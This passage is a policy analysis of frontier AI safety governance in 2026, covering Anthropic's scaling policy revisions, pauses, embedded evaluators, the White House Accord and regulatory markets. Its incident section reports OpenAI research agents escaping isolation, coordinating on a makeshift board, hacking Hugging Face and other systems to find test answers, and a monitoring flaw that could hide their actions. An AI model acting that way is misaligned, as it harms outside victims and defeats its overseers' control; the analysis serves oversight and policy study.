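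When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described its original hopes for the policy. Its own staff would build safeguards faster because they would treat them as a condition of launching a model. Other companies would adopt similar policies, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act as well. Some of the later safeguards would be too hard for one company to put in place alone, but Anthropic expected governments to see the danger and help by then. The promise would thus be easy to keep at first and harder later, when others were supposed to be bound too.

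### Nine versions in under three years

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them from 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research; allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three |
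| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for models that could help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
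| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public report |

Anthropic could correct a bad rule within weeks, and some of these changes tightened the policy. But it could also loosen rules it found hard to keep. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses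 posed minimal risk, then doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin.

Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards. The company said it made the change because the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's defences, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal the model.

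Anthropic had the most trouble with the AI research threshold, which it added in version 2.0 and rewrote four times in the next two years. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its previous rate and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If models normally improved each year by the equivalent of a 9-fold increase in computing power, they would now have to improve by the equivalent of an 81-fold increase.

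### What version 3.0 commits Anthropic to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The company says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally.

| If models can... | Anthropic will... | Every developer should make a strong argument that... |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
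| Help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than any past catastrophe | Apply those safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same is true of well-resourced teams |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk | Its models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
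| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and test its models' behaviour and safeguards more thoroughly | No state, malicious employee or model with dangerous goals is likely to cause a catastrophe |

The right-hand column is far more demanding. For the last threshold, it would probably require security that could stop states from stealing a model and controls on what even the chief executive could do with one. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

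Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. By early April it had met two of them, but one was only to launch security research projects and the other was to write an internal report. A harder goal involved Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. Anthropic aimed to build an in-house method of finding them that matched everyone in the programme. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early.

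Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall danger from its public models and any riskier ones it uses internally, and explain whether the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high but goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare itself with those rivals. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report.

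External review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions. Reviewers see a nearly complete text and may publish criticism, but not confidential details. They can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to redact, and that the conditions for compulsory review are narrow.

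### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 describes what Anthropic will do in three situations.

- If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
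- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A close race against a careless rival triggers neither of the two promises to delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is most reckless when it has a narrow lead over a hostile rival. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but this is a statement of intent, not an obligation. Both promises also require good evidence about competitors' secret work, and Anthropic concedes it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Auditors working inside every developer could supply some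 of that information.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has had a related clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Like the exception in the second version of Anthropic's policy, the clause starts from a high standard that the company may lower in response to others. As Williams and Freund point out, version 3.0 reverses the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic now begins from a lower standard and raises it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two designs could lead to the same conduct, but the older one requires a company to explain why it is lowering its safeguards, while the newer one allows it to comply by doing nothing.

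### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic argued mainly that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Gan's model only partly supports this argument. In the model, a lone slowdown still reduces the danger, but the model assumes that all developers are equally careful, while Anthropic fears that less careful ones would take its place. Whether a lone pause does harm depends on how much less careful they are, which the policy does not estimate.

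Anthropic also found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case to put to other companies and governments.

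Governments had meanwhile moved slowly, and Anthropic saw little interest in AI safety at the federal level in the United States. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND has defined a level of security that would stop the most capable states from stealing a model, but considers it currently unachievable and likely to need help from national security agencies.

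Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that Anthropic had a motive to decide it hadn't crossed a threshold if crossing it would force the company to pause. This temptation grows with the sacrifice a promise requires, and it is hard to remove while the company that made the promise also judges whether its condition has been met.

### Did the promise give way when it became costly?

Critics said that Anthropic had abandoned its promise just as it was about to matter. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower threshold and kept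 only the higher one. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, without waiting for the model to cross the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied that the policy had always been open to revision and had always included an exception in case rivals were careless. He accepted that many people had understood it as a firm promise to pause even if rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He thinks such a promise was a mistake, because nobody could predict in 2023 when a pause would do good. He would rather people judged each change on its merits than treated any loosening as a betrayal.

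Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revision, but this also supports the critics. A rival or a government has reason to rely on a promise only if it expects the company to keep it when doing so is expensive. If the company can rewrite the promise at that point, the promise is closer to a forecast of what the company will do. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy and must consult the Trust, but nobody outside the company can block a change.

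Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came round to it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they think was the best option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they felt little had been lost. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open, and that Anthropic has not pushed for regulation as hard as its own argument implies it should.

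### The threshold arrives

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic decided that it had met the remaining AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic announced this on 10 November in a filing for its stock-market listing, and based the decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself.

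METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had reached a similar view slightly sooner. It had examined part of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. This is evidence that an outside reviewer will disagree with Anthropic in public. But other researchers can't easily check METR's work. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the company had redacted a lot of METR's accompanying report on the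 speed of Anthropic's research. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Under version 2.2, the higher of the two research thresholds was dramatic acceleration of AI research. If Anthropic had crossed it under that version, it would probably have had to pause or invoke the exception, because it now believes that the safeguards it had planned for such levels may be impossible for one company. Under the current policy, crossing the threshold requires external review of heavily redacted reports and triggers the promises about competitors, but it doesn't require Anthropic to stop training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic chose to postpone training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. A company can evidently show some restraint without a binding promise, but the company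 decides how much.

### What the policy achieved

The policy worked best inside the company. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It began using the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. This is Anthropic's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the policy, but the safeguards are specific and other companies have since adopted similar filters. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked because a public goal makes many departments cooperate on work that each might otherwise neglect. In his view, the goal must be difficult but achievable, and the vague and enormous demands of ASL-4 never had the same effect.

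By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to have such a framework. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced these companies and lawmakers, though they may also have been responding to the same public concern.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes one way recruiting can spread responsible practices to rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits Askell and colleagues' point that AI researchers have unusual leverage. It also suggests that less expensive practices are more likely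 to spread. A rival can copy a filter or publish a framework at moderate cost to win over recruits, but a long pause could cost it far more than a few recruits are worth.

Amodei now describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants legislation to slow the whole industry instead. Mathur writes that, under this proposal, government agencies or licensed private organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of any that were too dangerous.

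## The 2026 incidents, the pauses and the White House Accord

Between April and September 2026, AI agents run by frontier developers repeatedly got into outside computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by running programs and reading websites. The companies responded by pausing some of their training, holding back a product and inviting in outside evaluators, mostly without being legally required to. Their conduct is some of the best evidence of how much a developer will voluntarily give up for safety.

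### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents responsible came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced their safeguards to see what they were capable of. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere.

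OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. The agents got round both restrictions and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. In July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. None of this improved their scores, because they had misjudged how OpenAI marked the test.

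The agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and the account of someone using another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more broadly, and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Hugging Face breach is a clear case of an externality, because Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents but had to investigate the attack and deal with the consequences.

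### Eight weeks from first access to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed such access at around this time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call decided that the test could continue. |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and the agents got back online. |
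| 11 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. It then connected its agents to the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report. |

OpenAI went public only a day after it worked out that it was responsible. But eight weeks had passed since an agent first got online, and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company had seen its models reach the internet in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen.

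OpenAI intervened after the agents crashed one of its own services, and again after an alarm about misuse of its own credentials. We would expect this from a company that bears all of its own losses but only part of the losses it causes others. But ignorance also explains a good deal of the pattern, because staff can't weigh a danger to people outside the company if they don't know about it.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to investigate independently. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted them to events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and June and the days when OpenAI discovered what had happened. Redwood Research adds that the investigation's scope did not include checking OpenAI's own report, and that the investigators changed the structure,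 emphasis and tone of their text after feedback from the company. The public therefore knows about the missed warnings mainly from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing them.

Early disclosures are bound to be incomplete. Hugging Face first reported access to limited internal data while it was still assessing the effect on customers. It added findings about customer content 11 days later and then corrected the length of the attack, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A law that demanded a full account within days would lead to errors, so requiring a quick notice followed by corrections would make more sense. The Next Web notes that European reporting rules may not cover a model used only inside a company, as this one was.

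### The pauses

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company attributed these decisions to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework therefore had some influence on what the company did, but it is hard to say how much, because the evidence about Astra arrived within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, which was a public embarrassment.

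In September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the time to set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, some of which relied on previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

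Nobody outside the company had to agree that this was enough. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when the findings came out in late October, three weeks after training resumed.

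OpenAI also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused some of its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Both steps caused delays, and the first also lost OpenAI sales. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how large a sacrifice the September pause was. In it, a racing developer accepts a month's delay only if that cuts the total hazard by about 8.3 per cent, so an 11-day pause would have to cut it by about 3 per cent. A company whose agents had just escaped for the second time in three months could easily expect a reduction that large from fixing its defences. The pause may well have been sincere, but it didn't require OpenAI to act against its own interests.

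### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Researchers had recently left his company and voiced fears about where AI was heading. The first step he proposed was to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with standing access inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Google DeepMind and xAI also supported the call to slow down, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

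The July attack shows why standing access matters. Outside evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it evaluates models and hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But its argument is hard to dispute in this case, because the model that did most of the damage was never going to have a pre-release test.

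Meanwhile, Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation inside the company, estimates that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI help with research. Staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, though this figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

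Most of the period METR measured came before the essay, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. It is better evidence for Amodei's worry than for hypocrisy, because if a year now brings two years' worth of progress, evaluators have half as long to examine each advance.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. They feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over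 the full text of reports.

By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that the company cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and that METR may publicly dispute any redactions. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

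Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can give the bank orders, and the bank doesn't choose them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and has no power to stop anything. METR does avoid one common conflict of interest by taking no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models.

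Redactions can also have much of the effect of a veto. In its report on the speed of Anthropic's research, which began before the embedded scheme, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, because METR could describe it.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

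Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors get the access each project needs rather than an employee's access. Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This restriction could matter a great deal. In late May only one internal team knew that agents were getting online. Under these terms, an evaluator who had heard about it in conversation could not have published it without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof.

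Staff may also be nervous about talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees while it was finalising these contracts. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while the company said all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute helps explain why METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff.

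### What the accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for these layers.

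| Layer | What each company should do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and for hacking or other unintended access to computer systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
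| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls and monitoring work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee both sets of reports and make sure that the company deals with problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer covers the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. It applies during training, so it should also cover models a company never releases. A board committee that reads an outsider's report might also have connected the warnings of May and June.

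But the accord is voluntary. Although Trump called it "morally binding", it contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certificate. It doesn't specify what an auditor must test or who the auditors will be. Each company therefore picks its own auditor and can agree with it on what the audit covers. A company could claim to have complied after hiring a lenient auditor to examine a narrow question. In Gan's model, the accord also leaves the pace of the race unchanged.

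Mondaq sees an advantage in this looseness, because rules that prescribed every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, which is fast by the standards of lawmaking. That speed was possible because the accord left the hard questions open, and setting dates for them took another two months.

By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had evaluators at work or under contract, and OpenAI presented its four agreements as fulfilling the accord. All the signatories still had to meet the December and January deadlines. Open Magazine's account of the signing, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. A new federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces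 AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

Four leading developers had backed slower development by the autumn, but they didn't sign a contract to slow down. Competition law is one obstacle to such a contract. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several developers agreed to release no new models for six months, their customers would lose products that competition would have brought them, and a court might see the agreement as little different from a cartel that limits output.

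A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court said that anyone who thought competition itself was harmful in an industry should take the argument to Congress.

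The law leaves other options open. A company may slow down on its own, as OpenAI did, and rivals may lobby together for a law that binds all of them. They can usually share information about hazards too. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. An agreement on pace is much harder to defend. Companies can ask the Department of Justice for a letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but the letter doesn't stop customers from suing for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because it gives companies a legal defence when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has sponsored for national defence. The accord has no legal force, so it gives companies no immunity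 for the regular meetings on safety standards that it provides for.

This may be partly why Amodei began with evaluators, which each company can adopt separately, and why developers that say they want to slow down keep asking for legislation.

### How much the companies gave up

The pauses count against the simplest version of the market-failure argument, in which a developer does nothing for safety unless a law requires it. OpenAI stopped its most important work twice in two months and held back a product while rivals were free to continue. Anthropic gave outsiders a view of its operations that few companies in any industry would allow. Concern for reputation, pressure from staff and fear of what the models might do all seem to have had some influence on these decisions.

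The more careful version of the argument predicts some safety, but too little, and the record fits it fairly well. The companies acted after the damage and decided for themselves how long to pause, when to resume and whom to let in. The September pause lasted 11 days, whereas even the limited common rule in Gan's model adds a year. The companies also had private reasons to look careful then, since the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems and both companies were seeking very high valuations from investors.

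Some people are suspicious because the same companies were asking for rules that would bind their rivals, including the mandatory audits that OpenAI came to support. These requests are weak evidence of motive, because a developer that sincerely wanted to slow down would ask for a common rule, and a market leader that wanted to burden smaller competitors might too. The details of each company's proposal are better evidence, especially whether the rule would constrain the company's own next model.

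A better test of incentives is what a developer does when the danger falls on outsiders and the public hasn't heard about it. The weeks from late May to early July come closest to that situation. OpenAI could have suspended one internal test for a few days with little disruption, but its staff chose to continue. They misunderstood what they were seeing, so this was probably not a cold calculation. But a company has less reason to build internal reporting that corrects such misunderstandings when the people harmed by them are mostly other companies' customers.

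## Regulatory markets: competing private regulators licensed by government

The White House accord lets each company pick its own auditor, and nobody can reject a lenient one. In a regulatory market, companies would still choose their regulator, but only from private regulators that the government had licensed and whose licenses it could revoke. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* in December 2019. They later expanded the paper into *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which a law journal published in 2026.

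### How the market would work

The government decides what result it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as keeping the public confident that the roads are safe. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, if they can show that their methods achieve the result. Companies must buy oversight from one of them but can switch to another. Each private regulator writes its own requirements, inspects its clients and can fine them. If its clients miss the target, the government can attach conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

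Under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because every licensed regulator would have to achieve the same minimum result. A regulator that found a cheaper way to achieve it would win clients. Private regulators would do more than certifiers, because they would also write the standard.

### An example, from target to lost licence

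Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to the danger that a frontier model could help terrorists make biological weapons. The private regulators here are red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find out what harm they can get it to do.

1. The government announces when it will start licensing red-teaming companies, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one.
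2. It appoints a group of experts and gives them a general principle. A licensed company's work must justify high confidence that the best known attacks on a model would not help people outside governments to produce dangerous toxins.
3. Red-teaming companies apply. The experts decide what "high confidence" means in practice and license those whose methods are good enough.
4. Developers choose among the licensed companies, which test their models.
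5. The experts re-examine the licensed companies, often at first, and add more specific requirements as they learn.

Suppose one of these companies approves a model, and the government's own testers then get the model to explain how to make a toxin. The experts would ask whether the company had missed an attack a competent tester should have known about. If it had, they could suspend its licence until it improved its tests, or revoke the licence if this kept happening. Its clients would then have to sign with another licensed company.

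### The argument from speed

Hadfield and Clark think legislatures and government agencies are badly placed to write technical rules for AI and keep them current. Governments have mostly left the details to industry standards bodies, whose standards have so far been about procedure. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, calls on a company to adopt objectives such as fairness and to assess its effects on people, but the company decides what fairness means and how to measure it. Most of the experts on the standards committees also work for companies that will use the standards. Hadfield and Clark accept that engineers can decide how to keep a boiler from exploding, but they don't want engineers to decide how much discrimination a hiring system may produce, because they consider that a political choice.

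A private regulator could change its tests without waiting for a legislature. It could also raise money from investors and hire engineers at market salaries. In 2017 Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's whole budget was about $6 billion. Clark and Hadfield hope that safety teams will leave the big developers, start companies and sell their methods to the whole industry.

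China has written technical rules for AI quickly without a regulatory market, which weakens the claim that only a market could keep up with the technology. It brought in rules for generative AI in August 2023, and by 2024 its standards body had turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. Hadfield and Clark attribute some of the speed to the Communist Party's presence inside Chinese companies, and they note that nobody knows how the tests affect the quality and cost of the models.

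In a regulatory market, the government must also work quickly to notice new dangers and set targets for them, measure whether each regulator is meeting its targets, and act against those that aren't. If a regulator's tests become useless and the government takes a year to find out, the regulator's clients may have released several models in the meantime. Clark and Hadfield argue that overseeing 5 or 10 regulators is easier than overseeing perhaps 1,000 companies. That is true for AI in general, but there are so few frontier developers that a government might have as many regulators to watch as developers.

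The government must also be able to do without any regulator it wants to punish. Clark and Hadfield draw this warning from the example of credit rating agencies, which tell investors how risky a bond is. From the 1930s, American financial rules came to depend on these agencies' ratings, but no public body checked whether the ratings were accurate, and the agencies gave top ratings to many of the mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. By then, so many rules relied on the biggest agencies that the government couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw their approval.

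### Voluntary versions

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) credits Hadfield and Clark as one of his main inspirations, but his scheme would be voluntary for developers. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards and audit their member developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort (the law of wrongful injury) for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

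Ball defends the liability protection by comparing AI developers to telephone companies, which we don't hold liable when fraudsters use their lines. AI has so many uses that, in his view, making developers pay for every misuse would be like making them pay for everything people do with human intelligence. He also worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first real safety standards for AI, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived.

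The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a company's secure environment and harms outsiders. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in July 2026, so certification would probably not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face.

A developer's incentive to join depends on how much it fears being sued. If it expects to pay $10 million a year in damages for misuse, it gains by joining as long as membership and the extra precautions cost less than that. If it expects to win nearly every case and pay only $1 million a year, it may stay out. Ball's scheme would therefore attract few members where liability law is weak, which is also where developers have the least reason to be careful. People harmed by misuse could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person will often be unable to pay damages.

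Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, has promoted similar model legislation for states. It calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs, a term since used in a California law and a federal licensing proposal. Joining is also voluntary under Fathom's model, but companies get less legal protection in return. A court would presume that a verified company had taken reasonable care, but a victim could still win by proving that it had not. Ball considered such a presumption as an alternative to full protection, and thought it might lead some companies to stay out.

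| Proposal | Must a developer join? | What it gains | What it loses if its regulator loses its licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield | Yes | Permission to operate | It must find another regulator |
| Ball | No | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others | The protection |
| Fathom | No | A presumption in court that it took reasonable care | The presumption |

### Paying regulators to catch companies or to deter them

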